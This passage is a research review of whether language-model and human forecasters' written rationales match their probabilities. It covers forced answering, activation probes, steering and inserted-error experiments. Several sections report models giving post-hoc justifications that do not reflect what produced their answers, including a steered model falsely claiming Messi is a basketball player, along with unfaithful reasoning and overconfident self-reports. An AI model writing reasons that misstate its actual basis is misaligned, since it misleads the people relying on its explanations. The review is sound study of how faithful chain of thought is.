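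For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, participants' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Across all the judgments, the two groups' answers correlated with each other at 0.77 to 0.99. On this view, a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. A forecaster who says that a central bank governor's hint influenced the forecast may be right, but anyone who had read the same news might have guessed that too.

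These findings have limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and conceded that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also asked for reasons after the judgment, so a rationale written during forecasting should suffer less from forgetting. The correlations in the applicant study are imprecise because each covers only five details. Each participant also saw only one version of the application, so the correlations describe group averages and the study could not measure how much any one person relied on each detail.

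### Inferring the weights from many cases

Policy capturing, or judgment analysis, measures how much each cue influences an individual's judgments. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe it as a way to bring out the consistent policy behind a person's inconsistent judgments. The researcher presents many cases in which the cues vary, records the person's judgments, and uses regression to estimate each cue's weight. The researcher can then ask the person to state the weights and compare them with the estimates.

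Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that a central bank will raise its interest rate in eight invented cases, one for each combination of three cues.

| Inflation above target | Wages rising fast | Governor hints at a rise | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.08 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.22 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.22 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.28 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.42 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.48 |
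| No | Yes | Yes | 0.48 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.62 |

The four forecasts with a hint average 0.50 and the four without average 0.20, so the hint adds 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.10 for inflation and 0.10 for wages. The hint therefore has 60% of the total weight, and the other two have 20% each. Suppose the forecaster says that inflation counted for 60% and the hint for 20%. If the bank leaves its rate alone after a forecast of 0.62, an analyst who trusts the stated weights will blame the error on too much concern about inflation. But the forecasts indicate that the hint caused the error, since this forecaster gave 0.28 without it.

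Early studies of this kind mostly involved clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein, which found serious discrepancies in every study that compared stated weights with estimated ones. Almost all of those studies also found some agreement, which Nisbett and Wilson attributed to professional training that teaches people what the weights should be. They suggested asking experts for their weights before they see any cases, or for the weights a typical colleague would use, and checking whether reports made afterwards are any better.

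Policy capturing has its own weaknesses. The calculation above assumes that each cue adds a fixed amount. But in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) found that when two stockbrokers rated shares based on 11 factors, the effect of one factor often depended on others. Birnbaum (1976) found that a cue had less effect on people's predictions when more cues were available. A weight of 0.30 estimated from cases with three cues may therefore be too high for a forecast based on twenty news articles.

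Real cues also tend to move together, as inflation and wages often do. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* reports that the usual measures of a cue's importance often disagree when cues are correlated, and recommends using the expected change in the judgment per unit change in the cue. Invented cases avoid this problem but include some unlikely combinations of cues.

The estimated weights are also not always a better guide than the stated ones. In *Comparing the Efficacy of Policy-Capturing Weights and Direct Estimates*, researchers measured people's job priorities by one method or the other and used them to predict choices among hypothetical offers three weeks later. The estimated weights predicted better when the researchers assumed that a strength in one respect could not make up for a weakness in another, but the stated weights predicted better under a different assumption.

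### Newer evidence that people know their own weights

The strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers argue that older studies underestimated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. In their experiments, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they gave each attribute and how they had decided. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices, including shortcuts such as deciding on a single attribute. A model that weighs all the attributes fit best for only 40% of participants.

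Stated and estimated weights agreed well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes. About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also compared participants with outside observers, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were still lower, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants were less accurate about their method, and only 35% to 47% reported it entirely correctly.

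These conditions were favourable because the attributes were on the screen and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Participants could assign weights only to the listed attributes, so the experiments did not test for influences like the position of the stockings. The choices also concerned what people liked among options described by nine attributes, whereas a forecaster has to judge what will happen from evidence that has not been sorted in advance. People may well know roughly how much they relied on the considerations they examined, yet miss an influence that they would never think of as a reason.

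Policy capturing needs many judgments from the same judge, and people get tired and remember earlier cases. Input perturbation is easier to do well with language models than with people because a researcher can give a model hundreds of varied cases, each in a fresh conversation.

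## Agreement between the rationale and the probability

An analyst can compare a rationale with the probability given with it before anyone knows the outcome. Sometimes this takes only arithmetic, but other cases require repeated runs of the same question or readers who haven't seen the probability.

### Checking the arithmetic

Suppose a model forecasts whether a bill will pass this year. Its rationale gives a 60% chance of a vote, a 50% chance of passage if there is a vote, and no chance otherwise. These figures imply a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the model answers 0.45, the stated steps don't account for the other 15 percentage points.

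The statement about other routes matters because, if the bill could also pass as part of a larger package, a 37.5% chance of passage in the 40% of cases without a vote would bring the total to 0.45. The rationale would then be incomplete but wouldn't contradict the number. Rounding matters less, because even if "60%" means 55% to 65% and "50%" means 45% to 55%, the product lies between about 0.25 and 0.36, well short of 0.45.

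Most rationales contain too few numbers to check their arithmetic against the forecast probability. A text that calls a vote "likely" and passage "uncertain" is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. In the system built by Cao and colleagues, a formula computes the probability by combining the agent's stated multipliers, so the two always agree. They also tried letting the agent weigh the factors in prose and choose the final probability itself. The Brier score was 0.0815 with this method and 0.0764 with the formula, but the test covered only 37 events. The test also measured accuracy, whereas checking the arithmetic would require comparing the agent's own probability with the one the formula would have given.

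Correct arithmetic also doesn't guarantee that the listed factors are the ones that influenced the forecast. In stock forecasts that resolved on 22 April 2026, the agent listed news about an Iran ceasefire as a factor only about half the time, although the news was a main driver of the market's rise and often appeared in the agent's search summaries. When the agent didn't list the news, the arithmetic would be correct whether the news had no effect on the forecast or influenced one of the other multipliers.

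### Reconstructing a hidden probability

For rationales without numbers, a researcher can delete the final probability and any sentence that reveals it, then ask readers to estimate it from the remaining text. If the model's forecast was 0.95 and the readers' estimates range from 0.60 to 0.75, the text doesn't convey the forecast's confidence.

The gap between the readers' estimates and the model's probability means little on its own. The researcher also needs to know how much the readers differ from each other, because readers who disagree widely can't all be close to the model's number. A second group should estimate the probability after seeing only the question. Anyone who knows that central banks usually leave interest rates unchanged might guess 0.85 without a rationale, and in that case a close reconstruction is weak evidence that the rationale conveyed the model's probability.

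No published study appears to have done this with forecasts. The nearest is *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025), which used 270 factual and mathematical questions. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about each question, answered it and stated its confidence. GPT-4o-mini then read only the reasoning, listed the candidate answers and predicted which one DeepSeek would give. Podolak and Verma computed the entropy of the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to the candidates. Entropy is high when several answers seem possible and near zero when one dominates.

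When the reader had about 3,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, its entropy and DeepSeek's stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.57 in absolute value. The two measures were almost equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.841 and 0.851 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Podolak and Verma's conclusion that almost all of the confidence signal was accessible in the text seems too strong. Two measures can be equally good at detecting errors while disagreeing about many individual questions, and a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in ranks unexplained.

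The prompt also told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and the published example contains the sentence "My confidence is high". A reader that finds such a sentence doesn't need to infer the model's confidence from the evidence. A similar study of forecasts would have to remove these remarks. It should also ask readers for a probability, since entropy can't show that a rationale supports 0.70 when the model's forecast was 0.95.

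### Scoring agreement with the probability in view

Karvetski and colleagues scored human rationales for sixty patterns, two of which concern agreement between the rationale and the forecast. "Forecast and Rationale Align" applies when the forecaster gives the highest probability to the outcome they treat as most likely in the text, and the uncertainty they express there matches the size of the forecast. "Forecast and Rationale Misalign" applies when either condition fails.

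Align had the largest positive weight in both regressions. For single forecasts, an Align score one standard deviation higher went with a Brier score about 0.023 better relative to the crowd, with the other patterns held constant. The weight for Misalign was −0.005. For a forecaster's average accuracy over a season, which uses a different scale, the weights were 0.046 for Align and −0.031 for Misalign. People whose reasons match their numbers appear to forecast better.

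The scores may not measure agreement, though. GPT-4o had the probability when it scored the text, so it could interpret an ambiguous rationale to fit the number. It rated nearly every rationale as at least partly aligned, so most of the variation must be between partial and clear alignment.

The scores also depended heavily on the prompt. When GPT-4o judged Misalign alone instead of with the other 59 patterns, it gave the maximum score to 497 of 500 rationales. A related pattern, "Forecaster Error", covers mistakes such as describing a small chance and then entering a large probability. GPT-4o gave this pattern the maximum score in 473 of the 500 rationales when judging it alone, but found it in fewer than 1% of the full set of rationales when judging all 60 patterns together. The two rates can't both be right, and the higher one is hardly credible.

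Align also had a small positive weight in a regression that predicted how useful other forecasters found a rationale, even after the researchers accounted for the rationale's length. This may be because the Align score partly reflects a general quality of the writing, such as clarity. If so, that quality may also explain part of the score's link with accuracy.

### Running the same question again

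A third check is to run the same prompt many times and compare the rationales and the probabilities across runs. If nearly identical rationales come with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, the rationale doesn't determine the probability. If some rationales cite a poll and others cite a court case, but the probability is always 0.60, it may not depend on either argument.

A researcher could run each question twenty times and have someone who can't see the probabilities group the rationales by main argument. If the probabilities vary as much within a group as they do across all twenty runs, the main argument explains little of the variation.

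Existing studies mostly report how much the forecasts vary and don't compare the rationales systematically. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) obtained three forecasts from the same input for each of 6,075 survey responses, and found that about 96% of the variance lay between responses rather than between repeated calls. The forecasts were therefore highly stable, but the remaining 4% corresponds to a standard deviation one-fifth of the overall one (√0.04 = 0.2). If probabilities had an overall standard deviation of 0.25, repeated runs would typically differ from their average by about 0.05. An analyst shouldn't look to the rationales to explain a difference that small between two forecasts.

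*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) found even less variation, with probabilities staying within 1% across runs. Its system used the lowest available temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The text probably varies very little at that temperature too, so the result can't show whether the probabilities depend on the text.

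The same system offers a more useful way to study the question, because it also records the chance that the model would have written each of several other numbers. Its forecast is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their chances. If the model had a 50% chance of writing 0.30, a 30% chance of writing 0.40 and a 20% chance of writing 0.20, the forecast would be 0.31. When the rationale comes before the number, a wide spread among the likely numbers would mean that the same rationale could easily have been followed by a different forecast.

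Comparing different models is less informative. Yang and colleagues gave their models identical news and market data and found large differences between the forecasts. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, from the same model family, differed more than almost any other pair. Yang and colleagues took such differences as a sign that the models reason in fundamentally different ways. But two models could also give the same reasons and different probabilities, and we can't tell which happened from the probabilities alone.

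### Scattered answers, steady confidence

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied repeated forecasts from an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. The questions were open-ended, such as which court would hold a hearing, and the model gave an answer and its confidence in that answer. They ran each of 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, for a total of 29,600 forecasts.

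| | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs giving the question's most common answer | 66% | 30% |
| Average number of different answers per question | 1.86 | 3.50 |
| Correct runs | about 37% | 33% |
| Average stated confidence | about 50% | about 50% |

Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6, after which the model began to produce malformed output. Average confidence stayed near 50% throughout, although the text must have changed considerably, because different answers usually need different reasons.

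This is weaker evidence that the text and the number are separate than it first appears. Average confidence should stay constant when accuracy does. The problem was that confidence was about 13 points too high. Averages can also hide opposite changes on individual questions, and the experiment measured answers and confidence but not the reasoning between them.

The answers may also have varied less than the table suggests. At the highest temperature, 33% of runs were correct but only 30% gave the most common answer. If the researchers had grouped all the correct answers to each question together, the first figure couldn't exceed the second, so they probably put some answers with the same meaning in separate groups.

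Repeated runs can still expose a problem that no single rationale would reveal. Suppose three runs each name a different court as the one that will hold a hearing, with a confidence of 0.5 and a rationale that fits that confidence. Only one court can hold the hearing, so the probabilities should total at most 1, but they total 1.5. Podolak and Verma mention a more extreme example from earlier work, in which a model gave one answer with 100% confidence and then a different one with 95%.

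### How training separates text from number

Training can reward a good probability without requiring a rationale that explains it. The prompts in Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting data told the model how its answer would be scored. If the stated confidence is *p*, the score is

−(1 − *p*)² for a right answer and −1 − *p*² for a wrong one.

If the answer's true chance of being right is *q*, the expected score is highest when *p* = *q*, where it equals *q*² − 1. The rule therefore rewards the model for choosing the most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly. The formula doesn't include the reasoning, so two runs with the same answer and confidence get the same score, even if the reasons are sound in one and irrelevant in the other.

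Reinforcement learning on a score like this still affects the reasoning, because the model becomes more likely to write whatever tends to come before high scores. If careful reasoning leads to better answers, training should encourage it. But a model that has been overconfident about elections can also raise its score by giving a probability of 0.7 where it used to give 0.9, whether or not its text expresses more doubt. Some training methods deliberately optimise the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Sarfati and colleagues describe one called DCPO, which they tested on mathematics. It separates the two because training both on a single score can make improving accuracy conflict with improving calibration.

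The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* learned its reports and its probabilities from different targets. GPT-5.1 wrote the target reports. It knew how each deal had ended, but its instructions were to use that knowledge only to decide which facts deserved attention, and to base every claim on information available at the forecast date. The target probability that a deal would fail without a higher bid came from a formula:

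target = *α* × (market's probability of failure a week later) + (1 − *α*) × (1 if the deal failed this way, 0 if not).

The weight *α* is 0.3 when the companies announce the deal and falls to zero as the deal nears its end. Suppose the market-implied chance of failure is 10% a week after the announcement. The target is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 = 0.73 if the deal later fails, and 0.03 if it succeeds. The public evidence at the announcement could be the same in both cases. The two target reports would probably emphasise different parts of it, but the method doesn't require the report for the failed deal to lead a reader to anything near 0.73.

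However, learning from better reports apparently helped the model produce better probabilities, which suggests that the two are related. When the researchers trained the model without the hindsight-guided material, its Brier score (weighted so that good and bad outcomes counted equally) worsened from 0.151 to 0.183.

When the system is in use, it also produces the final rationale and the final probability separately. The model generates five probabilities and five draft reports for each deal. The final forecast is the median probability, while GPT-5 combines the drafts into one report and checks them against the source documents. If three drafts rely on an outdated bid, GPT-5 may correct the text, but the median will still come from the original five forecasts. The published report could then give the current bid alongside a probability influenced by the outdated one.

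### Consistency across questions

Researchers also use "consistency" to mean agreement between a model's answers to logically related questions. If a model gives a candidate a 0.5 chance of winning an election, it should give 0.5 to the candidate not winning. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule and nine others, including rules for paraphrases, combined events and conditional probabilities.

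They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. For a question and its negation, with probabilities *p* and *r*, the measure is

−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*)).

The measure equals zero when *p* + *r* = 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failure, while 0.5 and 0.51 give about 0.0001. The tolerance is sensible because the same forecaster's probabilities vary a little from run to run.

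More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. On questions from prediction platforms, one measure of average inconsistency correlated at 0.85 with the Brier score across forecasters. On questions generated from news articles, the correlation for the trading-profit measure was 0.49. These figures are imprecise because each comes from only about a dozen forecasters, many of which share a model or a model family.

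According to the 2024 version of the paper, the forecasters that reasoned step by step wrote out their reasoning and a probability, and GPT-4o-mini then extracted the probability and summarised the reasoning. All ten checks compare only the probabilities. A model could therefore pass with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 while supporting both with irrelevant arguments, or fail even though each rationale fits its own probability.

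Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its probabilities to make them more consistent. This improved consistency on the checks for which they optimised it, but not on others, and it didn't improve accuracy. Because the adjustment takes place after the model has answered, it can change a probability without changing the reasons given for it.

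### Why a mismatch tells more than a match

When a rationale and a probability disagree, the rationale cannot fully explain the probability. An analyst should first rule out causes outside the model, such as an extraction error, a median over several runs or a later statistical correction. Even then, the mismatch doesn't identify what produced the forecast or show that the written reasons had no effect. In the example of the bill, the reasoning about the vote may have influenced the 0.45 along with something the model left out of the rationale.

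Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a good post-hoc justification would also agree with the number. A model that reached 0.45 out of general habit could write that the chance of a vote is 75% and the chance of passage after a vote is 60%. A reader who hadn't seen the forecast could easily multiply these to recover exactly 0.45. Repeated runs wouldn't expose the problem either. If the model produces a number first and then writes reasons to fit it, similar texts will still come with similar numbers, and the relationship will look closer if the model is better at writing such reasons.

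*Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) instructs a judging model to compare the explanation with the reasoning trace even when both give the same answer, because the model being judged may guess an answer in the trace and then present it as the result of careful derivation. The judge can catch a guess this way only if it is visible in the trace. To look for a guess that the model made before it wrote anything, researchers have to intervene, for instance by forcing the model to answer with its reasoning left empty.

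## Experiments on whether the forecast is fixed before the reasoning

The simplest way to test whether a forecast depends on the reasoning is to remove the reasoning and ask for the forecast alone. Sarfati and colleagues did this in July 2026 with Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. Most of their other experiments used a related 8-billion-parameter model, which Eternis made by training the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning.

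As in the experiment with repeated runs, the questions are open-ended and the model states its confidence in its own answer, here after writing out its reasoning. Unlike the probability of a yes-or-no event, this confidence applies to whichever answer the model gave, so 0.6 confidence in one court and 0.6 in another are different forecasts. The prompt usually includes five news articles.

The researchers work for Eternis, which builds the forecasters, and Goodfire, which builds tools for reading models' activations. Silico, Goodfire's AI platform, ran the experiments with human feedback. Both companies would benefit if activations proved more informative than a model's text, so an independent replication would be valuable.

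### Forcing an answer

In forced answering, the researchers write the start of the model's reply. After the usual prompt, they insert an empty, closed reasoning section and the marker that introduces the answer, so the model can only continue with an answer and a confidence. Sarfati and colleagues collected ten forced and ten ordinary responses to each question and compared them on the main test set and two sets of Al Jazeera questions.

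| Questions | Rank correlation between forced and ordinary confidence | Forced answer matches the usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 0.78 | 56% |

The "usual answer" is the answer the model gives most often when it reasons freely. The model's confidence was about the same with and without reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues concluded that confidence does not depend on the reasoning and that most answers are set before the reasoning begins.

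A high correlation in confidence between the two conditions does not establish that the forecasts stayed the same. A model could produce one just by being more confident on easy questions than on hard ones in both conditions. The answer can also change while the confidence stays the same. On a yes-or-no question, a model that moves from "Yes" with 0.7 confidence to "No" with 0.7 confidence has lowered its probability for the event from 0.7 to 0.3, but a comparison of confidence alone would show no change.

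On the main test set, the answer differed for a third of the questions, but sampling noise may explain some of these differences. Suppose a model answers A in 60% of runs and B in 40%, whether or not it reasons. Two batches of ten runs would have the same most common answer only about 61% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. The paper doesn't report how often two batches of ordinary responses agree with each other, which we would need to know to interpret the 67% agreement. The reasoning may therefore have changed the answer for fewer than a third of the questions.

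Agreement was lowest on the early-2026 questions, whose prompts contain hardly any news. The reasoning may have more influence when the model must rely on its own knowledge, but the question sets also differ in other ways.

### What the reasoning added

Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test set by 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led the model to the right answer on 4% of questions and to the same wrong answer on 72%. On the other 24%, it presumably switched to a different wrong answer. About two-thirds of forced answers were wrong, so the 4% is only about eight questions.

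In the 72% of cases where the model would have given the same wrong answer without reasoning, a flaw in the written argument probably didn't create the error, although better reasoning might have caught it. The text is a more plausible source of the particular mistake in the 24% where the model switched from one wrong answer to another.

A single forced pass also gives the probability of each candidate answer. Reasoning increased the leading candidate's probability on 67% of questions. When the forced answer was wrong, the correct answer was usually missing from the candidates. The researchers sorted the questions into thirds by how widely probability was spread over the candidates.

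| Spread of candidate answers | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest third | 54% | 56% |
| Middle third | 35% | 39% |
| Widest third | 9% | 13% |

Sarfati and colleagues write that reasoning helps only in the middle third, but the widest third gained the same four points. With about 100 questions in each group, these gains are too imprecise to rank. A small classifier that used the spread, among other signals, to decide when to skip the reasoning still cut generated tokens by 30% to 47% while keeping accuracy within about one point.

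An unchanged answer doesn't imply that the reasoning was bad or misleading, since it may have confirmed a sound first answer. One test question asked where the second leg of a football tie between Rangers and Club Brugge would take place. A model that has learned where Brugge plays its home matches can answer at once. If it then writes that Brugge's home ground is the Jan Breydel Stadium, the rationale may correctly report the fact behind the answer. Forced answering shows that the model didn't need the written steps to reach its answer, but not that those steps misreport what it used.

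### Predicting errors from activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. To train one, researchers leave the model unchanged, record its activations on many forecasts with known outcomes, and fit the classifier to predict which forecasts were right. They often evaluate the probe by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right forecast higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the probe scores every right forecast above every wrong one.

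On the 8-billion-parameter forecaster, probes that read only the activations from the prompt, before any reasoning, predicted whether the forecast would be right with an AUROC of about 0.76. Sarfati and colleagues take this to fit their finding that much of the forecast is fixed early. But all ten responses to a question share one prompt, so such a probe gives them all the same score and can only separate easy questions from hard ones. It might do so partly by detecting whether the news contains the answer. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news contained the answer and 26% to 33% of the time when it didn't. *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, a 2026 paper on the timing of answers, distinguishes predicting whether a model will be right from finding when its answer becomes stable.

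A probe that read the activations late in the reasoning was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.044, compared with 0.093. When the model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and at 75% it was right 44% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues describe this overconfidence as a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge. The evidence for this is thin in this model, because the probe and the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758). The researchers had also trained the probe on known outcomes but left the stated confidence uncorrected. A simple correction that lowers a stated 0.93 to 0.70 and a stated 0.75 to 0.44 might work as well as the probe. When the researchers tried such a correction with another model on mathematics problems,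 the corrected confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

Their results for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, are better evidence that activations contain information missing from the stated confidence. The probe had an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.691 for stated confidence, and it kept its advantage when the researchers excluded responses in which the model had already written a probability while reasoning. Still, stated probabilities can summarize a model's behavior well. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's underlying belief from many responses and used it to predict the model's other outputs. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of responses, but it did much worse in weak models.

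Even an accurate probe outputs only one number, so a missing article, an obscure topic or a question with many possible answers could each produce the same score of 0.2. A probe trained to detect one of these conditions would still show only that the information is present in the activations. *Before the Choice* (2026), which studies how models represent alternatives they don't choose, lists the model's use of decoded content as something to establish separately.

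### Reading and changing the answer itself

To test whether a model has an answer before it reasons, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes to predict the answer the model would give, right or wrong, from its activations at the last token before the reasoning. They tested five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions in four subjects. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.99 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Reasoning generally improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the answer there was probably not yet fixed when the reasoning began.

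They then tested whether this information affects the answer. The probe gives a direction in activation space that separates "yes" from "no". While the model wrote its response, they added a multiple of this direction to the activations at every token. This flipped correct answers more often than an equally large change in a random direction did. The experiment shows that the direction can control the answer, but because the change continued throughout the response, it doesn't isolate the effect of the model's state before reasoning.

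The text that came with the flipped answers is a clear example of post-hoc justification. In one sports question, the unaltered model stated a true premise and answered correctly. After the researchers altered its activations, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered incorrectly. A reader would attribute the error to a false belief about Messi, although the alteration caused it. In other cases, the model stated only true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. None of the five models had the reasoning training that forecasting models now usually receive. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried, the probe direction rarely flipped answers.

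### Stopping the reasoning partway

Forced answering removes all the reasoning, but researchers can also remove only part of it to see when the answer settles. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut off a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the answer often didn't settle until the last two steps.

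Their results also give a reason not to judge the influence of reasoning by its effect on accuracy. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet it changed more answers than on any other task except algebra. It must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected. A gain of 1.9 points in forecasting could therefore reflect little influence or a lot, so comparing the answers themselves is more informative.

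Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, the models relied less on reasoning when the sums were easier.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with what the text had revealed so far. They used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (mostly recall) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer by probing its activations, forcing it to answer, and having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far. Gemini could decline if the text hadn't yet indicated an answer.

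On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, while Gemini became accurate only after more of the text was available. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast Gemini's did, where zero means that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

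On an MMLU question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% confidence to DeepSeek's eventual answer before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction was initially an answer that was right for Python 2, but it changed when the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3. An analyst could reasonably treat that remark as part of what produced the answer.

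Written changes of mind generally deserve some weight, but less than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. In the reported counts for DeepSeek on MMLU, however, they were about twice as frequent in responses with lower or varying confidence (0.045 per step) as in those where the probe stayed at 90% or above throughout (0.020 per step). The timing was also inconsistent, as changes in the text tended to come after changes in the probe for DeepSeek on MMLU but before them for GPT-OSS.

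Other studies also find that models settle on an answer during the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report that models typically move from temporary guesses to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. Later steps do not change the answer's probability. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* found that the internal and written answers matched on 61.9% of steps across nine models and seven benchmarks. So even when the reasoning produces the forecast, the step that mattered may come early and be followed by several paragraphs of less relevant argument.

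Forecasting is difficult to place on this scale from recall to hard science. A GPQA question is hard because the answer takes several steps to work out, and writing the steps helps, but a forecasting question may be hard because nobody has the decisive information yet. In Sarfati and colleagues' widest third, where the model was usually wrong, 5% of prompts contained the answer, compared with 16% in the narrowest third. More reasoning can't supply a missing fact, so a forecast can be both difficult and largely settled before the reasoning. Boppana and Sarfati co-authored both studies, so the two are not fully independent evidence.

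### Putting errors into the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues also changed reasoning instead of removing it, by altering one sentence and letting the model continue. In an algebra problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so the answer was 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, so in this case the answer clearly depended on the written step.

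Cox and colleagues found that removing a model's reasoning and replacing it can give opposite results. When they removed the reasoning and left an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and subject. When they replaced it with reasoning for a wrong answer, more than half the answers on anachronisms changed in every model, even though reasoning usually added little to accuracy on that subject. The models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers, but they often followed bad reasoning when given it.

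A researcher can learn only a limited amount by contradicting a sentence in a forecast rationale. Suppose a model cites a unanimous committee vote, and its forecast changes when the researcher changes the vote in the rationale. This shows that the model can respond to text about votes, but it might have made the same forecast without the original sentence. To find out, the researcher must also test the forecast with the sentence removed.

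In RFEval, Han and colleagues used inserted errors on a larger scale, with 7,186 problems across seven tasks. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for each problem, and the researchers put it at the start of the tested model's reasoning. They counted a case as faithful only if the text was coherent and the inserted argument had some effect. By this definition, 49.7% of cases were unfaithful.

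That figure isn't the share of answers fixed in advance, because most failures were breaks in coherence, for example when a model dropped the flawed argument without comment and gave a different answer. Ignoring someone else's mistake may be right, but the text then doesn't explain the answer. Only 24% of cases in code and 28% in mathematics were faithful, compared with 70% in legal questions, where several lines of argument may be defensible. Across models, the share of faithful cases ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B.

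In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning on examples lowered the rate of faithful cases, from 60% to 46% in MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% in Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that this kind of training rewards correct answers and format without rewarding reasoning that leads to the answer. These results may matter for forecasters, since the Eternis forecasters were also trained with reinforcement learning, but nobody appears to have run the RFEval test on them.

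### Forecasters that depend more on reasoning

The results for one 32-billion-parameter model may not hold for others. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), GPT-5's accuracy on questions that require combining several facts rose from 14.6% without reasoning to 64.9% with it. On single-fact questions it rose from 20.1% to 41.4%. Many of those correct answers can't have been available before the reasoning, so a forced early response couldn't have revealed them.

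Gains in forecasting have usually been smaller. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* found that telling models to think step by step improved Brier scores by 0.016 on average, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reasoning improved Qwen3's accuracy by about five points, and GPT-5 gained from larger reasoning budgets, with diminishing returns. The accuracy of Llama 3.1, which had no special training in reasoning, fell from 30.0% to 27.4% when it was told to reason first.

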